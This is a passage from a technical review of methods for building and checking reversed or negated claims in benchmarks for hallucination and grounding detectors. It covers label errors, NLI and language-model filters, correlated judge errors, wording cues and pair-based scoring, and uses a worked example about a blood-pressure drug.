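In another PAVE example, the claim, rated "true", is that loopholes in the federal tax code reward companies for moving jobs overseas. GPT-4o's refutation describes tax credits for companies that invest in the United States. A tax code can include both, so the refutation doesn't contradict the claim.

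In the tax example, the intended relation is "contradicted" but the actual one is "not addressed". The two-way verdict "ungrounded" is still correct, and only a three-way label is wrong. In the Romney example, the intended relation is "supported", so the label is wrong in both kinds of test. A tester who needs only two-way verdicts can therefore tolerate some drift in false claims or contradictory evidence, but not in cases meant to be supported.

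### How wrong labels change a score

Wrong labels lower the score of a good detector. Suppose a two-way detector gives the correct verdict in a share *a* of cases, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong. Assume also that the detector is no more or less likely to make a mistake when the label is wrong. It then matches the label in two situations:

- The label is right and the detector is right, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *e*) of cases.
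- The label is wrong and the detector is wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*e* of cases.

Adding these gives the measured accuracy:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 14% of labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 86%. A detector that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788, or about 79%. The wrong labels shrink the gap between the two detectors from 10 points to about 7, so a test needs more cases to tell them apart.

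In PAVE's label-consistency check, 14% of semantic-level cases failed, but the confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 26%. If 7% of the labels were wrong, a measured accuracy of 79% would mean a true accuracy of about 84%, and if 21% were wrong, it would mean a true accuracy of 100%. An audit of 50 cases is therefore enough to reveal a problem but not to correct a score precisely.

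The error rate also depends on how many verdicts the test allows. Suppose 14 of 100 intended contradictions fail, with ten becoming "not addressed" and four remaining "supported". All 14 labels are wrong in a three-way test, but only four are wrong in a two-way test, where a perfect detector would score 96%. In a three-way test, a mistaken detector may choose the third label instead of matching the wrong one, so the second term of the formula becomes (1 − *a*)*eq*, where *q* is the chance that the detector's mistake matches the wrong label.

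### Detectors that share the labels' mistakes

The formula assumes that label errors and detector errors are independent. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of different kinds of label error by scoring detectors against several altered versions of the TRIVIA+ labels. The table compares the Claude judge with and without three worked examples.

| Labels used for scoring | Judge | Judge with examples |
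|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 74.9% | 73.8% |
| 15% flipped at random | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| 15% replaced by the labels of dissenting annotators | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| 15% replaced by individual dissenting labels | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Labels written by a language-model judge | not applicable | 93.0% |

For random flips, the formula gives 67.4% and 66.7%, close to the measured results. For SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question, the formula gives 68.0%, but the measured accuracy was 57.8%. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off for SelfCheckGPT's scores using the test labels, so the random flips probably changed the cut-off as well.

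Replacing labels with those of dissenting annotators lowered the judges' scores less than flipping labels at random did. The researchers suggest that people disagree mostly on difficult cases, where detectors also make mistakes. Some of the detectors' errors then match the wrong labels and count as correct.

The labels from a language-model judge had the opposite effect to random flips. They were right only 74.9% of the time, so if the two judges' errors had been independent, the judge with examples would have scored about 62%. It scored 93.0% because it made many of the same mistakes as the judge that labelled the data.

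The same thing could happen with generated reversals. If GPT-4o writes a passage about premiums that is meant to support a claim about bankruptcy, a judge based on GPT-4o may make the same error and accept the passage as support. A more careful detector would answer "not addressed" and be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that asking a model for hallucinations gives only an "illusion" of control over the labels, because the model may not follow the instruction and the supposedly faithful answers may contain errors.

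Shared mistakes can also change which detector appears best. Under the formula, a more accurate detector gets a higher expected score if fewer than half the labels are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 cases from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7% had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, fell from second to fifth place among nine detectors.

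The true error rate in those datasets may be higher. People reviewed only the 344 cases where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and three further checks approved that model's reasoning. A wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in the data.

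## How reversed cases are checked before use

A tester can remove many faulty reversals before running any detector. The checks are usually run in order of increasing effort: rules about wording, an NLI model, language-model reviewers, and finally people. The automatic checks also discard some good cases. Because these checks do much the same job as the detectors under test, the discarded cases may be the hardest ones for the detectors.

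### Rules about names, length and negation

Rule-based checks compare the words of the reversed claim with those of the original. A tester might require the reversed claim to keep every name and number, limit how many words it can add, and require a word such as "not" if the reversal should be a plain negation. For the drug claim, the number rule rejects a rewrite about patients under 40. A limit of two extra words allows "did not lower" but rejects "raised blood pressure in patients over 60 and caused dizziness".

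Rules miss errors in words they don't check. "The drug did not lower blood sugar in patients over 60" keeps the number, adds two words and includes "not", but the trial sentence doesn't mention blood sugar. Requiring the phrase "blood pressure" would catch this error, but someone has to choose the required phrases for every claim.

A reversed claim can also keep the original names but put them in the wrong roles. In *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023) wrote ten candidates for each claim, used a fact-verification model to remove those that did not change the label, and picked the one that scored highest on shared names and similar meaning. One original claim was about a song in a 1994 romantic comedy with the actress Charlotte Coleman. In the rewrite, Marmalade Atkins, a character Coleman had played, directed a 1948 comedy in which the songwriter Reg Presley played Coleman.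 The evidence contains all the names but does not mention the 1948 film, so "not addressed" seems a better label than "refuted".

### The two-way contradiction test

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FACTKG*, combined rules with an NLI model. They built about 108,000 claims to check against DBpedia, a database that stores facts as links between things. One link records that the shipyard Meyer Werft built the ship AIDAstella. To negate a claim that rests on a single link, they followed four steps:

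1. A language model trained on pairs of opposite claims wrote 100 candidates.
2. The researchers kept candidates that preserved every entity and contained a negation such as "not" or "never".
3. An NLI model compared the original with the candidate, then the candidate with the original. Both results had to be "contradiction".
4. The researchers reversed the label.

Contradiction is symmetric, so a perfect NLI model would not need the second comparison. Real models can change their answer when the order changes, and the second comparison catches some of these mistakes, but not those the model makes in both orders. Contraries and added facts also pass both comparisons, because a claim like "raised blood pressure and caused dizziness" contradicts the original in either order.

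An NLI model can also mistake unrelated text for a contradiction. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that bart-large-mnli, an off-the-shelf NLI model, gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. Kim and colleagues used a different model trained on the same kind of data, so it may have had the same weakness. This made their entity rule important, because it kept candidates on topic before the NLI check.

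The researchers also made false claims by swapping entities or relations, and they applied the two-way test to the entity swaps. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 of the substituted claims and agreed that 99.4% were refuted. The high rate is probably largely due to the database, in which a new entity had to be more than four links away from everything in the original claim. This rule prevents changes such as replacing "Washington, D.C." with "America" as the location of the White House. The students did not review the negated claims.

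A related filter worked less well for paraphrases. Kim and colleagues reworded claims in a conversational style and kept a version only if the original entailed it and did not contradict it. For 9.8% of the reworded claims in the test set, at least two of three reviewers found that important information had been lost. This filter can't reliably catch such losses, because a sentence entails vaguer versions of itself. A tester who wants paraphrases as controls should require entailment in both directions.

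The cut-off for the NLI score also matters. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), an NLI model checking FEVER claims was right 98.5% of the time when its confidence was above 0.99, but only about 68% of the time between 0.90 and 0.95. On scientific claims, it was right 90.1% of the time even above 0.99. Only about 40% of the claims in each dataset met the 0.99 cut-off, and a language model had to judge the rest.

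### Falling back on a plain negation

Rejecting a candidate reversal can leave a claim without one. *CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping a plain negation as a fallback. The system looks for hallucinations by having one copy of a language model judge a claim and another judge a counterclaim. If the copies accept both statements or reject both, they debate.

The language model writes two counterclaims at once, a plain negation and a freer version. For "Chairs with cotton seats are durable", the freer version might be that such chairs wear out fast. An NLI model checks whether the freer version contradicts the claim. If it does, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system uses the negation.

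Gupta and colleagues checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. They found that 78.0% of the freer counterclaims were correct, as were 95.6% of the counterclaims that the system finally chose. The freer counterclaims were least reliable for numeric claims, where only 63.2% were correct, compared with 84.5% for claims about qualities. Most rejected candidates were either neutral or about a different entity or property.

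The check also improved hallucination detection. The researchers tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that they turned into statements. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements, was 79.2% with negations alone, 82.5% with unchecked freer counterclaims and 84.3% with the full method. These scores measure how much a counterclaim helps a debate, so they are no reason to avoid plain negations in a test.

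The system used the fallback for 19% to 28% of claims, depending on the dataset, most often for claims with numbers or several clauses. It does not check the negation, although claims with several clauses are among the hardest to negate correctly. A tester who adopts this method should therefore run the negation through the later checks too.

### Language-model reviewers and NegHalu

Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write and to check the single-"not" rewrites in NegHalu. For each rewrite, they gave the model the background text, the statement and its label. GPT-4o then checked the result in three runs, at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.2 (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). Each run judged whether the new statement logically negated the old one and whether the new label was right. A case passed only if all three runs approved it on both questions.

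| Source of the statements | Negated | Kept | Labels balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 1,500 | 400 | yes |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 1,500 | 400 | yes |
| HaluEval, summaries | 1,500 | 400 | yes |
| BamBoo, summaries | 200 | 152 | no |
| BamBoo, single sentences | 200 | 136 | no |
| SelfCheckGPT-WikiBio, biographies | 1,357 | 462 | yes |
| Total | 6,257 | 1,950 | |

The difference between 6,257 and 1,950 includes cases the researchers dropped to balance the labels, so it is not a failure rate. All three HaluEval subsets ended at exactly 400, so the researchers probably cut them to a fixed size. The BamBoo pass rates of 76% and 68% are more informative, but some of the rejected cases may have been valid.

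The researchers read all the surviving cases and corrected 27 statements, 13 from HaluEval, 11 from WikiBio and 3 from BamBoo. They also reworded two double negatives in BamBoo. These corrections affected less than 2% of the cases, but the inspection focused on plausibility and real-world facts, not on whether the evidence strictly settled each claim. For example, the paper presents the statement that *The Messenger* did not star Michael Sheen as a successful reversal, although the evidence never mentions him.

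Unanimous approval from three runs of one model is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because changing the temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, and a misunderstanding is likely to recur in every run. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour its own output. They offer the varied temperatures, the unanimity rule and the manual review as safeguards, but only the manual review adds a judge other than the model.

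The reviewers also saw the intended label, which may have influenced them. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human-written rewrites with either the right label or a wrong one. GPT-4 accepted about 40% of the wrong labels on NLI examples, and GPT-3.5 did much worse. Both improved when they had to choose the label themselves. Newer models may be less swayed by a supplied label, but hiding it takes no extra work.

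Using a different model as the reviewer helps only to a limited extent. *Truth or Twist?* compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants on rewrites by five of those models. Judges from a different family than the writer, with no extra training on the dataset, agreed with people most often. But even the best judges' estimates of the share of labels that had changed differed from the human figures by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

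People found that every sampled rewrite of an NLI example had changed the label, while the judges' figures ranged from about 38% to 86%. On film reviews, the judges usually counted more label changes than people did. A filter based on these judges would discard many valid NLI cases and keep many invalid reviews.

### What human review adds

People can catch mistakes that all the models share if they judge the case without knowing the intended answer. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 edit evidence about contracts and eligibility rules in several ways, including reversing its meaning. A model that wasn't shown the expected label or the type of edit then judged whether the edited evidence satisfied a condition, failed it or left it unknown.

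Three people independently reviewed 400 randomly chosen pairs from the 6,913 that had passed. They judged the condition before learning what the edit was supposed to do, then discussed any disagreements. The edit followed its instructions in 97.25% of pairs, but the model's label was right in only 90.75%, leaving 37 wrong labels. This label error rate covers all types of edit, so the rate for reversals alone could be higher or lower.

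Human review is slow, and people disagree about subtle cases, so most projects check only a sample. They tend to draw it only from accepted cases, as Zhang and colleagues did and as PAVE did in its audit of 100 cases. This measures how many bad cases the filter kept but not how many good ones it removed.

### Why filtering can be circular

An NLI model or judge that checks reversed claims performs the same task as the detector, which is to classify whether two texts conflict. If the filter keeps only the contradictions this model detects, the test loses those that are difficult for the model.

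If a checker recognises 80 of 100 correct reversals, the filtered test keeps only those 80. Two equally good detectors, each able to recognise 80 of the original 100, can then get different scores. If the first comes from the same model family as the checker and makes most of the same mistakes, it might get 78 of the remaining 80 right, a score of 97.5%. If the second detector's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, it would get about 64 right, a score of about 80%.

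A higher score after filtering doesn't prove that this has happened, because removing wrong labels also raises scores. Zhu and colleagues reported that their filters increased the share of claims with a changed label from 84% to 95%. However, the classifier they used to measure this and one of the filters were both RoBERTa models trained on the HoVER dataset, so some of the increase was guaranteed whether or not the claims had improved.

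Some evidence from other tasks suggests that filters remove particular kinds of cases. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns that when models write both programs and the tests for them, filtering may discard correct programs that are too complex for the verifier. *InfoSynth* (2026), which generates programming problems, found that its filters disproportionately removed problems with many interacting constraints or exact numerical answers. Gupta and colleagues' filter likewise rejected numeric claims especially often, but many of those claims were faulty.

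### Using different model families

The most common way to keep a detector from being used to select its own test cases is to check the cases with models that are not under test. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes such a procedure for mathematics problems. A problem is kept if at least two of these held-out models reach the intended answer and the others do not agree on a different one. The held-out models may still share the detector's mistakes.

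Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when models judge which of two responses is better. They express the result as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if the correlation is 1. The ten judges in the main experiment had a correlation of 0.206, so they count as about 3.5 independent judges, even when they are unanimous.

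Strong models from different companies did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

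Agreement between model families is therefore limited evidence that a filter is right. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on 91% of filtering decisions for generated training examples. The researchers sensibly drew the sample before filtering, so it included cases that the filter would reject. But the figure shows only that replacing one model with the other would change few decisions, and both models could be making the same mistakes.

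Combining strong and weaker models is more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.88 to 3.83. Greater independence did not guarantee better decisions, however, as the mixture's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. These results come from judging preferences, and the correlations may differ when models judge contradictions.

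### Auditing rejected cases and using records

People can measure the filter's effect by reviewing cases it rejected. Suppose a filter accepts 700 reversals and rejects 300, and people review 100 from each group. They find 4 invalid cases among the accepted reversals and 40 valid cases among the rejected ones. The full test would contain about 28 invalid cases, and the filter would have removed about 120 valid ones, or 15% of all the valid reversals.

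The tester can then run the detectors on the valid cases that people recovered. If a detector scores 95% on accepted cases and 60% on recovered ones, the filter has made the test much easier. If both scores are about 95%, the filter has probably done little harm. This comparison is more useful than knowing which company made the checker, because it measures how the filter affects the scores of the detectors being tested.

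Taking labels from a structured record, as with Tayebi Arasteh's reversed trial results, avoids part of the circularity. However, filtering the claims with an NLI model afterwards may still remove the difficult ones. FactKG has this limitation because an NLI model influences which claims remain, even though the labels come from a database.

Another partial remedy is to have the NLI model compare the reversed claim with the original claim instead of with the evidence, as Kim and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues did. A detector may have to find the relevant sentence in a long report. This check doesn't use the report, so it can't remove cases just because that sentence is hard to find. But it works only if the evidence supports the original claim.

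### A procedure for the drug claim

For "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60", a tester could combine these checks as follows:

1. Have a person confirm that the trial sentence supports the original claim.
2. Require the reversal to keep "the drug", "blood pressure" and "patients over 60", and allow at most two extra words.
3. Run an NLI model on the original claim and the reversal in both orders, with a strict cut-off. Set failures aside instead of deleting them.
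4. Show the trial sentence and the reversal to two language models from different families, preferably one large and one small. Ask each to choose "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed", without revealing the intended label.
5. Have people settle disagreements and review random samples of both accepted and rejected cases, also without seeing the intended label.
6. Report detector scores separately for accepted cases and for valid cases recovered from the rejects. Mark any detector that shares a model family with a checker.

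The table shows where several candidates should fail, if they do:

| Candidate | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | passes |
| The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 | passes, recorded as a contrary |
| The drug did not lower blood pressure | fails the rules because the patients' age is missing |
| The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 and caused dizziness | fails the rules because it adds three words |
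| The drug may not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | fails the NLI test because both claims can be true |
| The drug lowered blood pressure in few patients over 60 | may pass the NLI test, but a person should reject it |

For the last candidate, the evidence doesn't rule out the claim if the trial sentence reports an average, because a large fall in a few patients could have produced that average. The candidate still looks like a contradiction, and both language models might accept it.

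## Wording cues that reveal the label

Even when every label in a reversal test is correct, a detector can predict the labels from the wording of the claims alone. If a tester reverses each supported claim by adding "not", a program that rejects every claim containing "not" would score 100% without reading the evidence. Length, writing style and the number of words a claim shares with its evidence can also reveal the label.

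### Negation words in NLI and fact verification

Much of the early evidence comes from SNLI, an NLI dataset written by crowd workers. Each worker read an image caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the correct label out of three for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

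Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction. Length also helped, because half of the sentences with 12 or more words were neutral. Word overlap was another cue, since 8.8% of entailed sentences used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Models that read both texts did much better on cases with such cues. The best one scored 93.4% on the cases the caption-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the cases it got wrong, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

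Schuster and colleagues found the same problem in FEVER. A BERT model that read only the claims scored 61.7% on three labels, where guessing would get 33.3%. In the training data, 83% of uses of "did not" and 88% of uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims, so banning "not" would leave other negative phrases as cues. A BERT model that read both claim and evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3% on the pairs they wrote for their balanced test.

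Most reversal tests have no "not addressed" cases, which makes wording cues more useful for guessing the label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results on FEVER using only the supported and refuted claims. A model that saw only the claim scored 79.1%, and a model that also saw the evidence scored 92.2%.

Models learn these cues partly because their training data contains few exceptions. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 MultiNLI training examples were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The cues also depend on who writes the sentences. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three strongest signs of contradiction were all negation words when lay writers wrote the sentences, but only one of the top three was a negation word when experts did.

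### Cues in text written by language models

Sentences written by language models contain stronger cues to the label than those written by crowd workers, at least in the one direct comparison here. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. BERT classifiers given only the generated sentences scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written version.

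In Mistral's data, 94% of the sentences containing "not" were contradictions. In the 133,629 training pairs from GPT-4, the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times, because swimming contradicts most of the activities in the captions. Telling a model to avoid "not" may therefore just replace one cue with another. Newer models may vary their wording more, but a tester can't assume they do.

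Cues also carry over between datasets. A classifier trained on the human-written sentences scored 88% on the GPT-4 sentences, higher than on its own test data. A detector could therefore benefit from a cue in a reversal test without training on that test, especially since some judges already tend to label negated text as hallucinated.

Style is a particular risk in reversal tests because of how they are usually built. If people wrote the supported claims and a model wrote all the contradicted ones, any sign of generated text reveals the label. A simple remedy is to have the same model paraphrase the supported claims.

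Reversals can also differ in length. *CaseFacts* first asked a model for plausible negations and told it not to simply insert "not". The resulting drafts were long, averaging 212 characters, and included conditions such as clauses beginning with "unless". A similar reversal of the drug claim would be "The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 unless they also cut their salt intake".

The researchers simplified the drafts because a model could have identified false claims by their length or detail alone. The new versions, phrased as general principles, averaged 108 characters. The simplification removes the most obvious cue, but claims of equal length can still differ in vocabulary. The dataset includes either a supported claim or its negation, never both, so a tester can't use it to check whether a detector changes its verdict between the two.

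### Scores that reflect how a benchmark was built

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. They report that in four of the datasets, the model's prompt contains a ready-made correct answer and a hallucinated one. To see how much the text alone revealed about the label, they built a control that measures only the similarity in wording between answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, where guessing would score 0.5. Most of the statements in NegHalu come from HaluEval.

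The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format. Its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the original score to the way the benchmark was built. This is plausible, but a model's natural errors may also be subtler than planted ones, which would lower the score even without a wording cue.

The control uses the reference answer, which a detector in normal use wouldn't have. Its score of 0.98 therefore shows that the answers differ in wording, but not that every detector uses the difference. SAPLMA, another probe, scored only 0.54 on the same data.

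Wording can reveal the label even when answers are freely generated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their control as performing at chance on such answers, but in their detailed results it scored 0.77 on HaluBench, one of the two datasets with freely generated answers. DRIFT scored 0.91 there, so it probably detected something beyond wording, but 0.77 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

### Evidence that gives away "not addressed"

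Cues can also come from the evidence. To create a "not addressed" case, a tester can leave the evidence blank, insert a fixed placeholder, or attach an unrelated passage. A detector can then learn to recognise a blank or a change of topic without learning what makes evidence insufficient.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested this with SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. They kept the supported and refuted cases comparable and changed only the evidence for the "not enough information" cases. After training on placeholders, a DeBERTa model had an F1 score of 1.000 for that label on other placeholders and 0.000 on passages that were related to the claim but did not settle it. Two other models gave the same result, with five training runs each.

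People confirmed that the evidence was insufficient in 54 of the related cases. The table shows the share of these cases that DeBERTa recognised after different kinds of training.

| "Not enough information" cases in training | Related cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% |
| Related passages found by keyword search | 69.1% |
| A balanced mixture of five kinds | 91.5% |

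Most of the errors were claims wrongly accepted as supported, which is the more harmful mistake for a grounding detector.

Training can even make a model that starts out well perform worse. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of the 54 cases with prompting alone, partly because it overused the label, but only 1.1% after fine-tuning on placeholders. After fine-tuning on a balanced mixture, it recognised 85.6% and also became better at identifying refuted claims.

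Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each way of constructing the evidence. For the drug claim, that would separate blanks and passages about a different drug from on-topic evidence, such as the sentence about measuring blood pressure at every visit. But on-topic cases need human review, because 10.8% of the 250 related cases the researchers checked were supported, refuted, ambiguous or invalid.

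### The audit of embedding-similarity thresholds

Word overlap can mislead researchers as well as detectors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match. Some software treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity is above a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited several such tools, including one that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning.

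That tool flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. Its similarity threshold was 0.60, and every altered instruction scored at least 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", for instance, left a similarity of 0.96.

Frias then compared reversals with faithful restatements of the same 20 statements, using nine embedding configurations. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal changed the embedding less than the restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. This seemed to show that embeddings barely reflect reversals of meaning, and it became a headline claim.

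The comparison was unfair because a reversal usually changes a word or two, while a restatement replaces most of the sentence. The reversals had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the originals, and the restatements only about 0.06. The differences in the embeddings could therefore have reflected the number of changed words. Frias dropped the claim, and a second one derived from it, after language-model agents reviewed the work under rules set in advance. With word overlap held constant, the reversal changed the embedding more than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

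To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four versions of each statement: a close and a distant rewording with the same meaning, and a close and a distant one with the opposite meaning. This gave 80 pairs across two tasks. The results depended heavily on which versions were compared:

| What the similarity score had to distinguish | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distant restatements from close reversals | 0.000 to 0.040 |
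| Same from opposite meaning, at similar overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Close from distant wording, for the same meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any restatement did. The unbalanced comparison therefore made every configuration look worse than guessing. In the balanced comparison, the configurations differed widely. The one in the audited tool was close to chance, but the two strongest scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling close reversals from close paraphrases.

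Correcting for overlap after the fact did not work reliably. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 75.0% on one set of rewritten instructions but 53.3% on another set from a separate writing session. The correction learned from one writer's sentences failed on another's because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two writers.

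The balanced set has only ten pairs of each type per task, one annotator labelled it, and one model generated the texts, so the exact scores are uncertain. The flaw in the original comparison is still clear because the gap in word overlap was so large.

### Triples of statement, reversal and paraphrase

In a grounding test, overlap can also help a bad detector score well. The next table gives the Jaccard similarity between the original trial sentence and four claims.

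| Claim | Correct verdict | Similarity to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | supported | 0.82 |
| The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 | contradicted | 0.67 |
| The medication reduced blood pressure in patients older than 60 | supported | 0.40 |
| The medication increased blood pressure in patients older than 60 | contradicted | 0.40 |

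A detector that accepts any claim with a similarity above 0.7 gets the first two right but fails on the third, because a faithful paraphrase shares fewer words with the evidence than the reversal does. No threshold can accept both supported claims and reject the one with "raised".

The first three claims form a triple: a statement, a reversal that changes one thing, and a paraphrase. Karim (2026), in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*, built about 300 such triples each for law, medicine, patents and finance, to train search systems to return the paraphrase and not the reversal. In one medical triple, the statement gives a metformin dose of 500 mg, the reversal changes it to 5000 mg, and the paraphrase keeps 500 mg but rewords the rest. In every triple, each text has 6 to 30 words, and the longest has at most twice as many words as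 the shortest.

Most of these reversals need no negation word because they swap opposites such as "increased" and "decreased" or "gain" and "loss". Each reversal outside the legal set changes a single term. Without Karim's training, the reversal appeared in the top ten results for 82% to 100% of queries.

The format suits grounding tests, but the labels would need checking. Some of Karim's changes, such as replacing "adults" with "pediatric" or the first quarter with the fourth, often don't produce a contradiction. Duplicates are another risk. They made up 22% of the triples in an early version of the legal set and raised the score for finding the paraphrase by 16 percentage points.

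Adding the fourth claim in the table gives a balanced design like Frias's. A detector then needs to distinguish "reduced" from "increased" in two claims that share equally few words with the evidence.

### Claim-only baselines

A claim-only baseline is the most direct check for cues in the claims. The tester trains a classifier on some of the claims and their labels, without any evidence, and tests it on the rest. All versions of a claim should stay on the same side of the split, so the classifier can't rely on having seen a similar claim. If half the claims are supported and half contradicted, accuracy well above 50% means the claims alone reveal something about the labels.

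A classifier that sees only the claim can also use general knowledge about which claims are likely to be true. Schuster and colleagues tested this on FEVER by replacing a claim-only model's pretrained word representations with random ones, which contain no such knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the model's advantage over chance came from patterns in the dataset.

A score near 50% is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might find a cue that this one missed. A test with reversed evidence also needs an evidence-only baseline. If a model wrote all the contradictory passages, their style could reveal the label even though the claims never change.

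When a baseline reveals a cue, deleting the affected cases can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed sentences. They suggest balancing the cue across the labels instead.

### Making "not" uninformative

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) balanced wording cues by keeping each claim fixed and changing the caption it was paired with. In SNLI, "nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. A language model edited the captions slightly to flip the label, so that each claim appeared once with its old label and once with a new one. The most predictive phrases then appeared with their usual label 50% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

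Schuster and colleagues' crossed design does the same for the drug claim. Each version of the claim, with or without "not", appears with both versions of the trial sentence, so it is supported once and contradicted once. A program that rejects every claim containing "not" gets two of the four cases right, the same as guessing.

A program could still get all four cases right by checking only for the word "not". It would accept a pair if both texts contain the word or neither does, and reject it otherwise.

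To block this shortcut, a test needs supported claims that contain a "not" the evidence lacks. Reversing statements that are already negative doesn't provide them. *LawngNLI* (2022), a legal dataset, reverses claims by both adding and removing negation, so about half its claims are negative. But a negative claim may still match a negative sentence in the evidence.

Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, used three prompts to spread negation across the labels in legal, medical and game-rule datasets. One prompt adds a negation that flips the label. Another adds a double negation that preserves it, and a third adds a negation about something the evidence doesn't mention. For the drug trial, the results could be:

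- "The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60" (contradicted)
- "The drug did not fail to lower blood pressure in patients over 60" (supported)
- "The drug did not cause dizziness in patients over 60" (not addressed)

The double-negation prompt is flawed because its template, "shall not", contains only one negation. A model that follows the template could reverse the claim when it should preserve it. Nananukul and colleagues checked 100 generated claims per dataset by hand, which should reveal whether this happened often. Double negatives are also awkward to read, and a detector could learn to label claims with two negations as "supported".

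Negating the opposite effect once avoids both problems. If the drug lowered blood pressure, the claim "the drug did not raise blood pressure" is true. The table combines this claim and three others with two versions of the trial evidence, neither of which contains "not".

| Claim: in patients over 60, the drug... | Evidence: it lowered blood pressure | Evidence: it raised blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
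| lowered blood pressure | supported | contradicted |
| did not lower blood pressure | contradicted | supported |
| raised blood pressure | contradicted | supported |
| did not raise blood pressure | supported | contradicted |

The evidence supports each claim once and contradicts it once, so any rule based on the claim alone gets four of the eight cases right. Checking whether the claim and the evidence both contain "not", or whether they use the same verb, also gets four right. To get all eight right, a detector has to combine the negation with the direction of the effect and compare the result with the evidence.

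## How detectors perform on reversed cases

A tester can score reversed cases one at a time or together with their originals, and the two methods can give very different pictures of the same detector. For a detector with two verdicts, the main measures are:

- *Accuracy on each label*: the share of grounded claims that the detector accepts and, separately, the share of ungrounded claims that it rejects.
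- *Flip rate*: the share of pairs in which the verdict changes between the original and the reversal.
- *Pair accuracy*: the share of pairs in which both verdicts are correct.

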